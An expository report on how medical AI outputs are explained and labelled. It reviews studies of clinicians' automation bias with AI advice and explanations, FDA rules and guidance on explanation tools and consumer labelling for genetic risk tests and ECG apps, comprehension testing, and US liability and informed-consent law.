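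In the first three experiments, nearly all of the improvement came from the AI's output, and the explanation made no significant difference. Participants in the non-medical task still became more confident as they saw more information from the AI.

Individual effects can be large even when the average is near zero. One of Nicolson's participants agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became more accurate and others less. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit, although those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. With ten participants, the study supports running larger trials but little else.

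The radiology experiment is the best evidence that a written rationale can help. In it, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group did best, 7.2 points ahead of the group with the bare diagnosis.

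Part of that lead may come from better advice rather than better explanation. GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step, getting 80% of cases right compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The chain of thought still did better after the researchers adjusted for this. But when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, its advantage was no longer significant. That test is strict because it drops the cases where the AI's help mattered most. The groups were also small, with 23 radiologists in one and 24 in the other, and GPT-4 is far behind the models available now.

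#### When the AI is right

Correct advice helps clinicians, and explanations sometimes make them more willing to follow it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after they saw a correct decision and heat map. When GPT-4 was right, the radiologists who saw its chain of thought gave the same diagnosis 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for those who saw only its diagnosis.

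Less experienced clinicians seem to gain most. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues as finding that explanations helped these clinicians but gave experts no significant benefit. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise reports that junior physicians improved when given a language model's lists of possible diagnoses, while specialists did not.

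*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit from explanations, but all the AI advice it tested was correct. In such a test, anything that persuades clinicians to agree with the AI will look like an improvement.

#### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion* reviews a reader study by Dratsch and colleagues that gives the clearest figures. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The study shows how readers respond to an error, but it doesn't measure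 how many patients would be affected, because real products may be wrong less often than this simulated one.

Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six answers. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with error-free advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

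Studies that compared explanations, unlike these two, give little reason to think that explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. In the radiography study, accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, and by 9.6 points among students, although they had a heat map to check. In the study of rare blood diseases, biased answers greatly reduced the physicians' gains, and adding a chain of thought did not restore them.

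Spitzer and colleagues argue that a chain of thought helps radiologists evaluate GPT-4's advice. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses gave that wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of assessments, perhaps because a long list seems complete and discourages other ideas. Those who saw the chain of thought did so in only 30%. But radiologists who saw only the diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely, in 25% to 31% of assessments.

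The radiologists probably did not check the reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through a faulty chain of thought, they followed it in 94% of assessments, compared with 91% when the reasoning was correct. They may have recognised the right diagnosis for themselves and ignored the text.

Clinicians can also trust a good device too little. With explanations, Nicolson's participants wrongly ignored the model more than twice as often as they wrongly followed it. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for the participants using it. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists. To be useful, an explanation therefore has to make clinicians more sceptical of wrong outputs in particular, because making them more sceptical of every output could make diagnosis worse.

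### Validation or reasons

Some researchers conclude that clinicians should rely on evidence that a device works, such as a good trial, and stop asking why it gave a particular result. Alex John London argues this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that many treatments backed by convincing theories turned out to be useless or harmful.

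Boris Babic and colleagues criticise the explanations themselves in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, so they describe the second model rather than the one that produced the result. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that people fill the gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions. A doctor who sees a red patch over a lung assumes that the model relied on the same feature she would have noticed there. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend "rigorous internal and external validation" instead, although they accept that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

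The best argument for explaining a single result is that validation measures a program's accuracy across a group, while a doctor treats one person. If a program is right about 95 patients in 100, that figure does not help the doctor work out whether this patient is one of the other five, but the reason for the result might. For example, the program might report a high risk of kidney failure because of a laboratory value that belongs to someone else. A list of the main inputs could reveal that mistake in seconds, but a trial could not.

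Defenders of validation can accept this example, because the doctor can spot a wrong input without understanding the model. They can point out that explanations in Jabbour's experiment failed to reveal errors that are harder to spot, such as a bias the model learned from its data.

A second argument for giving reasons is that a doctor who operates on a program's recommendation without being able to explain it seems to have handed over a decision for which she is still answerable. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a related worry, that clinicians may treat a black box as an authority and feel compelled to follow it. But doctors already act responsibly on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain, because they know how reliable the test is, combine it with other findings and repeat it if the result looks odd. An unexplained output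 likewise need not settle a decision by itself. This reply is good for a program that finds a bleed, because the doctor can check the scan, but weaker for one that predicts death within five years, because she cannot yet check the prediction.

Reasons may also matter to anyone who wants to contest a result or is asked to consent to treatment that depends on it. A colleague can dispute "the tumour has spread to this lymph node" but can hardly argue with "0.83", and a patient who agrees to an operation may think she is owed more than a number. A counterargument is that an unfaithful reason undermines both, because the colleague disputes a claim that played no part in the result and the patient relies on that claim when she consents. People can also challenge a diagnosis through second opinions and further tests, without access to the model.

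On accuracy, the experiments so far favour relying on validation rather than explanations. Most of the effect on clinicians' accuracy came from the AI's output itself, and explanations rarely helped them catch its errors. But the recommendation to rely on validation assumes that the device has been validated properly. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link few AI devices to a registered prospective trial, so for many products a doctor has neither a trustworthy explanation of the result nor strong evidence that the device works. The arguments for explanations based on responsibility and contestation do not depend on average accuracy, and they are strongest where an explanation consists of facts that someone can check without trusting the model.

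### FDA's warning about explanation tools

FDA acknowledges in its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that explanation tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence in its output. But it warns that tools not well designed and validated for the target users "could also significantly mislead users". It recommends that manufacturers test these tools but does not specify how.

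A separate appendix explains why the risk is greater with AI. A clinician can follow a simple decision tree from start to finish, but a complete explanation of a complex neural network may not be feasible even with full information about its inputs and weights. Users may therefore not be able to verify its recommendations easily. FDA expects more difficulty when users have little training in interpreting such output, when they must act urgently, when the model has no evident biological mechanism, and when updates keep changing it.

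The draft is more specific about usability testing in general. The manufacturer should show that users can find, understand and apply the information in real clinical decisions. For complex devices, it could run a small clinical study that records how users interpreted each output and what they did next.

The experiments suggest that a test of an explanation tool has to include wrong outputs as well as right ones, or a tool that merely persuades people will pass. The test should also compare outputs with and without the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, which shows how often clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI result. A manufacturer can also test whether clinicians read the explanations at all. *Explainable deep learning framework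 incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the reasons for some recommended insulin doses so that they made no sense, and did not tell the physicians. If physicians respond to these reasons as they do to real ones, the content of the explanation makes no difference to them.

Asking users whether they like the tool is a poor substitute, because the intensive-care physicians' opinions matched their attention so little. Higher confidence, which FDA mentions as a benefit, is not evidence of safety either. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy.

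### Whether an explanation makes independent review possible

US device law exempts decision-support software only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images cannot be exempt, so this condition matters for programs that work from written records.

FDA's example of an exempt program for kidney failure includes an explanation that clearly qualifies. The software lists treatment options from practice guidelines, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria and points out any missing data. A doctor can open the guideline and repeat the matching. Another exempt example compares a lung patient's daily steps with those of similar patients and notes the days without data. In both examples, the doctor checks the recommendation against information outside the software.

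SHAP values alone probably do not give a doctor enough to review a result. They would show which variables mattered most, which FDA says is missing from the mammogram program in its example. But knowing that age added 10 points does not let a doctor judge whether it should have added 10 or 2. She would also need the data and studies behind the model, which FDA asks for separately in its guidance on decision support. A stated confidence level is even less useful, because it does not show her the basis for the result.

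Written rationales are harder to classify. If a language model cites a guideline and quotes the relevant test results, the doctor can check both, even if the model reached its answer in some other way. Whether that is enough depends on what "the basis" means. A well-sourced rationale could be enough if "the basis" means the medical grounds for the recommendation, but not if it means the process inside the model, which no current rationale reliably shows. FDA's examples lean towards the medical grounds, but FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and none of the examples involves a language model.

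Clinicians who are able to review a recommendation also don't always do so. FDA's main concern is urgency, but the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and access to their usual reference material, and wrong advice still misled them. The statutory test is only whether the developer intends the software to enable review. FDA says that developers may in some cases need usability testing to find out whether their software does this, but it does not say how many wrong recommendations doctors should catch for the software to pass.

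## Writing and testing the instructions for patients who use the device themselves

A patient who uses a device at home cannot check its output the way a clinician can, so the instructions have to explain what to do next.

### What changes when the reader is a patient

FDA's 2001 guidance on patient labelling covers all kinds of devices. It recommends telling patients what the device is for, when not to use it, what its risks and benefits are, and how to operate it. FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends similar material for any patient who counts as a user.

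Patients need most of the same facts as clinicians, but written as actions. For example, a cardiologist's manual for a hypothetical app that looks for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, might give the app's sensitivity and state that the company did not test it on other heart conditions. The patient's version should warn that a normal result does not mean a healthy heart, and tell the patient to call an ambulance for severe chest pain whatever the app shows. It also has to tell patients not to stop taking a blood thinner because of one normal recording, which a cardiologist already knows but a patient may not. If the company's study excluded people with pacemakers, the patient's version should tell people with pacemakers not to use the app.

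An appendix to the draft lists questions for deciding what to tell users and when. They include where people will use the device, what else they will be doing, and whether the person who operates it will also interpret the output. For example, a daughter might take the recordings for a father with poor eyesight, and both would need to understand the result. The sentence about chest pain should appear on the screen that shows a normal result, because a frightened person is unlikely to open a manual.

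Clear writing cannot make every device safe for lay people. FDA warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. If an app misses most episodes in people with a certain condition, its maker may have to improve the app or bar those people from using it.

### Genetic health risk tests

FDA's most detailed rule on explaining results to consumers covers genetic health risk tests, which do not need AI. These tests check a saliva sample for a few DNA variants associated with a disease. FDA's *Classification of the Genetic Health Risk Assessment System* (2017) set out the rule, 21 CFR 866.5950, after 23andMe asked to sell such tests over the counter. The rule is a useful model for AI devices because in both cases a lay person receives a statement about the risk of a serious disease, cannot check how the device reached it, and may have no professional to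 ask.

#### What consumers and professionals receive

The rule requires one section for users and another for health professionals whose patients bring them the results.

| Subject | Section for users | Section for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Variants the test misses | The test does not cover every relevant variant, and a negative result does not rule out the others | Not required |
| Other causes of disease | Environment and lifestyle also affect risk | Not required |
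| Treatment | Do not use the test to decide whether to take a medication, or how much | Base treatment on tests or information that you consider appropriate for the patient |
| Anxiety | Some people feel anxious about results, and anyone who feels very anxious should speak to a professional before giving a sample | Not required |
| Further help | How to reach a genetic counsellor or similar expert | Not required |

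The professional section has only three statements, and none mentions that the test misses variants. A family doctor who reads only that section could be wrongly reassured by a negative result, just as the patient could.

The missing facts are in a separate technical section, which covers the exact variants, the test's accuracy, how often it fails and how the risks differ between ethnic groups. The company must put this section on its public website next to a plain-language summary.

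The rule also requires a pre-purchase page to describe the test's limits. If a disease is life-threatening or severely disabling and there are few ways to prevent or treat it, as with late-onset Alzheimer's disease, customers must also be able to decline that result. The page where they choose must explain what a positive result would mean and recommend talking to a professional first.

The rule excludes tests whose results are too risky for this approach, including prenatal tests, tests that predict how someone will respond to a drug, and cancer tests that could lead people to have dangerous procedures. FDA later regulated cancer tests separately, under an order titled *Classification of the Cancer Predisposition Risk Assessment System*.

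#### How the comprehension study works

A company must also show that lay people understand its material. The rule describes the study in unusual detail.

1. A physician or genetic counsellor justifies the choice of concepts that the study will test.
2. The company recruits people who resemble the intended users and vary in age and education. None of them may have used the test or dealt with the company before.
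3. Participants go through an education module that defines the terms and explains what genetic risk reports mean.
4. The company randomly assigns them to groups, gives them the labelling and sample reports, and limits their time.
5. They answer questions about the test's purpose, its limitations, its results, other factors that affect the results, and the appropriate action to take.

The pass mark is 90% correct answers for each concept, although FDA may accept a different criterion for some concepts. The company must publish the results, including how many people dropped out and why. Companies face no comparable general requirement to show that 90% of clinicians understand the instructions written for them.

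The pass mark is less strict than it looks. Suppose participants answer one question on each of the five concepts, and exactly 90% get each one right. The share who understand all five could be anywhere from 90%, if the same people make all the mistakes, down to 50%, if no one makes more than one. Guessing also raises scores. With four answer options per question, a company could reach 90% when only about 87% of participants knew the answer and the rest guessed.

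#### What the studies found

Companies have generally passed comprehension tests. Innolitics' *23andMe Personal Genome Service (PGS) Genetic Health Risk Test for Hereditary Thrombophilia* reproduces the file for 23andMe's first set of disease reports, which describes a study of 694 people with overall comprehension above 90%. Innolitics' *Helix Genetic Health Risk App for late-onset Alzheimers disease* gives comprehension rates of 90.6% to 98.4% among 244 people for an app that reports Alzheimer's risk.

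AncestryDNA's test for a variant linked to blood clots shows why the rule sets a pass mark for each concept. The company ran two studies, with 378 and 213 participants. In the first, overall comprehension was 93.2%, but Innolitics reports that rates for single concepts ranged from 83.7% to 100%, so an overall pass mark would have hidden the lowest result. Innolitics' *AncestryDNA Factor V Leiden Genetic Health Risk Test* also gives comprehension rates of 90.7% to 99.1%, which probably come from the second study, since the first had a lower minimum.

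Actual customers did worse in independent research. In the University of Michigan's *Consumers of commercial genetic tests understand more than many believe*, 1,030 customers of two companies answered an average of 79% of questions about sample reports correctly. About four in five of them were college graduates, so the general public might have scored lower. The comparison is loose because the study used different questions and different reports, which dated from before FDA authorised any such risk test. The companies' later reports may be clearer. But a company also writes its own questions and teaches participants the basic terms first, and both could raise its score.

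A study of people who have just gone through the education module shows how well the material can work. It is weaker evidence of how well the material works for customers, because those in a hurry may skip the equivalent pages.

#### A consumer report on cancer risk

In 23andMe's report on the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes, the wording for consumers differs from the technical information. Some variants in these genes greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and the 2023-era version of the report covers 44 out of thousands of variants. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, users are told that the test "should not be used to make medical decisions" and that a clinical laboratory should confirm results before anyone acts on them. 23andMe also warns customers that genetic tests can "be upsetting or raise questions about what the results mean".

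The technical information gives each variant's code, such as c.68_69del, and reports how often two laboratories identified the variant correctly. A genetic counsellor can use the code to order a confirmatory test for that exact variant, but most customers would have no use for this detail.

The indications for use simplify the test's coverage in a way that leaves out information customers need. They state that the 44 variants "do not represent the majority" of BRCA variants in people of most ethnicities, which a customer could take to mean that the test finds nearly half of them. According to FDA, the test covers more than 90% of the cancer-related variants among people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, about 30–40% among people of European descent, and only 5–25% among people of East Asian descent. A single sentence with the figure for the customer's own ancestry would be just as easy to read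 and much more useful.

Changes to a product can also make its warnings out of date. The previous version of 23andMe's report looked for three variants, and the new version looks for 44. FDA's summary of the new version lists all 44 but, a few lines later, still includes the statement that the test "detects only three variants". Under a predetermined change control plan, 23andMe can add more variants if they pass tests set in advance. Customers who chose to see the report will get an email when it changes, so someone who received a negative result years ago could learn that it is now positive. The instructions for such a product should warn people that their result may change even though their DNA has not changed.

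23andMe did not run a new comprehension study for the expanded report, but gave FDA real-world data, including customer service records, reports of harm and user feedback. In slides for a National Academies meeting, 23andMe (2022) had said that comprehension consistently exceeded 90% for each concept, and the report's basic message had not changed. Reusing that evidence is reasonable up to a point, but complaints reveal only the confusion that customers notice, and someone who wrongly believes that a negative result has cleared them of risk has no reason to call customer service.

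FDA does not review all of this material in advance. The current rule text, as reproduced by Innolitics, allows a company that has received its first authorisation for a genetic health risk test to sell further tests of the same type without premarket review, within limits. The company must still meet the comprehension requirement and publish the study.

### Heart-rhythm software

A wearable heart monitor raises similar problems more urgently, because the user may be ill at the time. FDA's *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022) contains the rule, 21 CFR 870.2345, for software that records and analyses an ECG for consumers. FDA created this category in 2018 for Apple's ECG app. The category now also includes products from Samsung, WHOOP and Withings, according to RegDataLab's *QDA — Electrocardiograph Software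 For Over-The-Counter Use Class II*. The rule applies whether or not the software uses AI.

FDA identified two dangerous ways of misreading the app's output. A person with acute symptoms might not seek treatment because the app shows a normal rhythm, and a person with a chronic heart condition might stop or change their treatment. In both cases the reading may be correct. The rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, and it can be normal because the person's medication is working.

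The required labelling is brief. It must cover compatible hardware, situations in which the app may perform poorly, the results of clinical testing, what the app measures and displays, and how to interpret the results. The rule does not dictate any warnings or require a section for doctors. A doctor who is shown a patient's recording may therefore have no information about the algorithm that labelled it, unless they look up the consumer's instructions.

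| | Genetic health risk tests | Heart-rhythm software |
|---|---|---|
| Separate section for professionals | Yes | No |
| Content for users | Detailed list of warnings and explanations | Five general items |
| Test of understanding | Comprehension study | Human factors and usability testing |
| Pass mark | 90% for each concept, unless FDA accepts another | None stated |
| Publication of the results | Required on the company's website | Not required |

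User testing of heart-rhythm software is closer to home use than user testing of genetic tests. The company must show that people can "correctly use the device based solely on reading the device labeling", interpret the output and understand when to seek medical care. A genetic test can pass if people choose the right answers, but users of a heart app also have to take a usable recording.

A related type of software looks for irregular rhythms in data from a watch's optical pulse sensor. Its rule appears in AGORA's archive copy of *Photoplethysmograph analysis software for over-the-counter use*. This software can run in the background and notify the wearer only when it finds something. Its instructions then have to explain what it means to get no notification, which is harder than explaining a result on a screen, because the wearer may have taken the watch off or moved too much for the sensor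 to work.

### Testing instructions on users

Both rules rely on human factors engineering, which studies how people use equipment and where they make mistakes. A company first lists everything the user has to do, then identifies the critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. If a device has any critical tasks, FDA recommends human factors validation, a final test of the product with people like its real users.

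Some of these tasks are physical, such as holding a finger on a sensor for 30 seconds, and testers can watch participants do them. Others are knowledge tasks, which depend on the user's understanding. Testers cannot induce chest pain to see whether participants call an ambulance, for example, so they describe a situation and ask participants what they would do.

It is better to ask participants what they would do in a specific situation, such as "You feel pressure in your chest and the app shows a normal rhythm. What would you do?" They then have to apply the warning without a hint, whereas the wording of "Can this app detect a heart attack?" makes the answer easy to guess. If participants get it wrong, testers ask why, because the warning may have been hard to find, understand or believe, and the company would have to fix each problem differently.

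FDA's appendix on usability evaluation is for AI devices that do not need a full validation report. The company may choose its own method, but it should set the protocol and analysis before testing and explain why the method is suitable. The test should check whether participants can find the relevant instructions as well as understand them, because at home they would have to do both. If the company relies on training to control a risk, it may have to test the training as well.

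#### Choosing the participants

Testing instructions on company employees and gadget enthusiasts is a poor way to learn whether the public will understand them. FDA recommends considering users' education, experience, and physical, sensory and mental abilities, as well as how often they will use the device. Frequency matters because a person who takes an ECG twice a year will probably have forgotten the instructions by the second time.

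A company may need several groups of participants because different users make different mistakes. With a heart-rhythm app, people with a diagnosed heart condition might change their medication, while people without a diagnosis might be more likely to dismiss a new symptom. If the company tests only healthy volunteers, it will learn little about the medication risk.

#### What a small test can miss

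FDA's general guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, which is enough to expose common problems. If a third of users would misread a message, there is only about a 0.2% chance that none of 15 participants would misread it.

A test with 15 participants can easily miss less common mistakes. If 5% of users would make a mistake, there is a 46% chance that no participant makes it, and if 1% would, the chance is 86%. Even when all 15 answer correctly, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. For an app with a million users, a 1% error rate means 10,000 people who might ignore chest pain after a normal result.

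A test with 15 participants also cannot show that a device meets a 90% pass mark. If 14 answer correctly, the rate is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 99%. With 694 participants, as in 23andMe's first study, an observed rate of 90% would have an interval of about 88% to 92%. A small test finds design flaws while the company can still fix them, and a large one estimates how many people misunderstand the finished material. A company that sells an AI device directly to the public arguably needs both, but the heart-rhythm rule does not set a number of participants for either.

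Neither kind of test shows what people do months later, when they are alone, frightened or used to ignoring alerts. A participant in a quiet room may correctly answer that they would call an ambulance, but wait until morning in a real emergency.

### How consumer instructions go wrong

#### Sentences that are too hard

Both the draft on AI devices and the genetic testing rule call for language suited to the reader, but neither sets a maximum reading level. Writers often estimate the level with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which gives the number of years of US schooling a reader would need:

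Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Part of the text in FDA's own rule scores poorly on this measure. The statement for users about missed variants includes a sentence ending with the warning that a negative result "does not rule out the presence of other genetic variants" related to the disease. The sentence has 37 words and 59 syllables, which gives it a grade of 17.7, beyond a bachelor's degree.

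A company could give the same warning in two sentences: "This test looks for only some of the gene changes that raise your risk. Even if it finds none, you could still have one it does not look for." They have 29 words and 32 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 3.

The formula measures only length, so a low grade does not guarantee understanding. "Your result is negative" is very easy to read, but some people will take it as bad news. People can also understand text with a high grade. In AncestryDNA's first study, participants answered 91.5% of the questions about the test's limitations correctly, although the rule required a similar warning. Companies can use the formula to find sentences worth rewriting, but they need a comprehension test to find out whether people understand the new version.

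#### False reassurance

A negative result can mislead even when the laboratory makes no mistake. Suppose 1,000 women of European descent have such a strong family history of cancer that 200 of them carry a harmful BRCA variant. If 23andMe's report covers 35% of those variants, it will identify 70 of the carriers and miss 130. Of the 930 women with a negative result, 14% still carry a variant, compared with 20% of the whole group. FDA puts a carrier's risk of breast cancer by age 70 at 45–85%, so skipping a proper test because of a negative result is a serious mistake.

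Critics raised this problem when the report covered only three variants. According to *23andMe Health Report Concerns Linger Amid* (2019), some called on 23andMe to provide genetic counselling, but the company said it had no plans to do so. Its chief executive, Anne Wojcicki, answered criticism from the New York Times editorial board by pointing to FDA's authorisation and to studies in which customers understood the reports well, including negative results.

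That reply is only partly convincing. A customer can correctly answer that a negative result does not rule out every variant and still believe that it rules out most. A better comprehension question would ask a woman with several affected relatives whether she still needs a clinical test. The rule's concept of "appropriate action" allows such a question but does not require it.

The best argument for selling consumer tests despite these mistakes is that they also reach people whom ordinary care has missed. *Study finds that learning of genetic health risks drives preventive action* (23andMe Research Institute, 2026) describes more than 1,000 customers who learned of a serious genetic risk. Of these, 82% had never had a genetic test for the condition, although 68% had a relevant personal or family history. The research comes from the seller and covers only customers with a positive result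 who agreed to take part. It therefore supports the claim that a positive result can be valuable, but it can't show how many people were misled by a negative result.

For heart-rhythm software, the equivalent mistake can cause harm within hours. The most useful instruction is that people with severe symptoms should get help without checking the app first, and it applies however accurate the software is. A company can reinforce this instruction by showing it before the recording starts, because once a normal result appears, it may be too late to persuade someone to disregard it.

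#### Anxiety and false alarms

The two rules treat anxiety differently. Genetic test companies must tell customers that anxiety about results is normal, give them a way to reach a counsellor, and let them decline the most distressing results. For heart-rhythm software, the FDA lists unnecessary medical procedures as the harm from a false alarm and does not mention anxiety.

A genetic test normally gives its result once, after the customer has had time to think, but a wearable can cause worry repeatedly. A watch can send an alert at any time, and an anxious wearer can respond by taking more recordings, each of which is another chance of a false alarm. The instructions should therefore explain how often to record and what to do after an alert, including when another recording would be pointless.

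Telling people not to worry is unlikely to be enough. A useful message states how urgent the finding is, which symptoms would make it an emergency, and whom to contact if the person has none of those symptoms. Companies should test the message on people who have just received a false alarm and on people who have just received a true one, because both groups will see the same words. They should also ask participants how worried they are and what they would do, because people could answer every comprehension question correctly and still go to the emergency department when they are healthy.

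## Informing patients when the clinician is the user

Someone who buys a heart-rhythm app gets directions written for a lay person. If her cardiologist runs similar software on her ECG in the clinic, the manufacturer normally doesn't have to give her any written information, because the cardiologist is the user. (FDA's draft definition of users could include her if read literally, but it is not binding.) What she is told depends on her doctor, her hospital and a handful of laws outside device regulation. Some of these laws entitle her to be told that her clinician used AI, but very few entitle her to an explanation of the result.

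### The learned intermediary doctrine

American product liability law usually requires a manufacturer to warn the people who use its product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug, or of many medical devices, must warn the physician instead, and an adequate warning to the physician is generally enough even if it never reaches the patient. Shapiro (2014), in *The Learned Intermediary Rule and Direct-to-Consumer Advertising*, counted 22 states that had adopted the doctrine and 48 that had applied it.

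In *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (Groban, 2024), a case about a device, the California Supreme Court set out the doctrine. The manufacturer must warn physicians of any more than negligible risk that the medical community does not already know. The physician then weighs the risk for the individual patient and tells her whatever is material to her decision. If the physician fails to pass on an adequate warning, the patient can sue the physician but not the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's warning was inadequate, she can sue the manufacturer but must prove that the inadequate warning caused her injury.

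Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy 26 times for severe depression. She says she was told only about short-term memory loss, and that the manufacturer never told her doctor about a risk of permanent amnesia and brain damage. Her doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway, and a federal trial court ruled against her for that reason. The California court disagreed, holding that a patient can also prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment, despite the doctor's advice.

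Doctors do not generally know which patients a particular AI model works badly for, so a manufacturer cannot excuse its failure to disclose this by saying that they already knew. Proving causation by the Himes route would be harder, because a woman whose cancer a program missed did not choose the program and probably had no chance to refuse it. She would do better to argue that the radiologist would have read the scan more carefully if the manufacturer had disclosed the weakness.

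#### Exceptions

O'Hern's opinion for New Jersey's highest court in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999) reviewed a few situations where courts have required manufacturers to warn patients because the physician has little role. One court held that the manufacturer of a polio vaccine had to warn people receiving it at mass vaccination clinics, because no doctor there weighs the risks and benefits for each person. Another court also required warnings to patients for oral contraceptives.

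In *Perez*, the court added an exception to the learned intermediary doctrine for advertising. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implanted in the arm, to women on television and in magazines such as *Glamour*. The women who sued said the advertisements never mentioned the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The court held that a manufacturer making such claims directly to consumers "should not be unqualifiedly relieved" of its duty to warn them. Other courts had been slow to follow by 2007, when *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* listed *Perez* as the only case supporting this exception.

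The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of US law that courts may choose to follow, states a more general rule. Under section 6(d), the manufacturer must warn the patient if it "knows or has reason to know" that health care providers will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

That wording could matter for AI. Suppose a nurse in a family practice photographs a patient's retina, and software reports no diabetic eye disease. Nobody in the practice can read a retinal photograph well enough to check. The patient could argue that this resembles the vaccination clinic, since no professional is exercising judgment about the result. The manufacturer would probably reply that the practice can still reduce the risk by following the label's instructions to tell the patient what the test does not cover and when to come back.

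The exception would become more important if clinicians stopped reviewing results. In Utah, a pilot project uses AI from the company Doctronic to help renew prescriptions. In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the project. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a licensed practitioner still authorises every request in the first phase. If a later phase dropped the practitioner, the manufacturer would have no intermediary to warn.

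#### What the doctrine assumes about the physician

The learned intermediary doctrine makes sense if the physician understands the product, deals directly with the patient and is the best person to advise her. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) identifies these premises and argues that AI complicates them, although the firm still advises drug manufacturers to rely on the doctrine.

AI that reads scans weakens all three. Clinicians often miss errors in an output or its explanation, so they may be unable to warn anyone else. The radiologist gets the manual but rarely meets the patient. The family doctor or surgeon who does meet her has only the radiologist's report, which may not mention the software. A warning about small nodules would therefore have to be passed on twice, and the second doctor may not know that the warning exists.

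The physician may not have read the warning. At the hearing in *Himes*, the manufacturer's lawyer said the doctor had never read any of the material the company sent him, and argued that a better warning would have made no difference. The court left that question open. If other courts accept the argument, a manufacturer could escape liability for a poor manual by showing that the doctor had not read it, and the patient would have no claim against the manufacturer for the missing information.

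*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care provider groups told FDA in October 2026 that manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate devices built on generative AI. The groups were arguing about who should be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, but if they are right, it is hard to see how providers can be learned intermediaries for these devices.

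### Informed consent

The doctrine leaves it to the doctor to inform the patient. The doctor's duty to do so comes mainly from the law of informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose what is material to the patient's decision to accept care. Around half of US states judge this by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and most others by what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

Whether the use of AI is material is disputed. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases. She allows for exceptions, such as when a patient asks directly. Medical custom supports her reading. Doctors do not usually tell patients about automatic ECG readers or rule-based risk scores, even though these affect treatment,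 according to Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), which summarises a *JAMA* article by Michelle Mello and colleagues.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues the opposite for radiology. Courts already treat it as relevant to consent when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside firm reads the scan. On this view, a patient has the same interest in knowing that software helped make the diagnosis. The note proposes a duty to acknowledge AI once it becomes a "meaningful participant" in the judgment. The duty would not require a technical explanation or give patients a right to refuse the software.

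The analogy is good when the doctor largely adopts the program's reading. It is weaker when the program only moves a scan up the queue, because the radiologist then reads the scan as she would have anyway. Many products fall between these cases, and a hospital could not always tell which case a product was closer to, because the same box on a scan may decide one radiologist's reading and be ignored by another.

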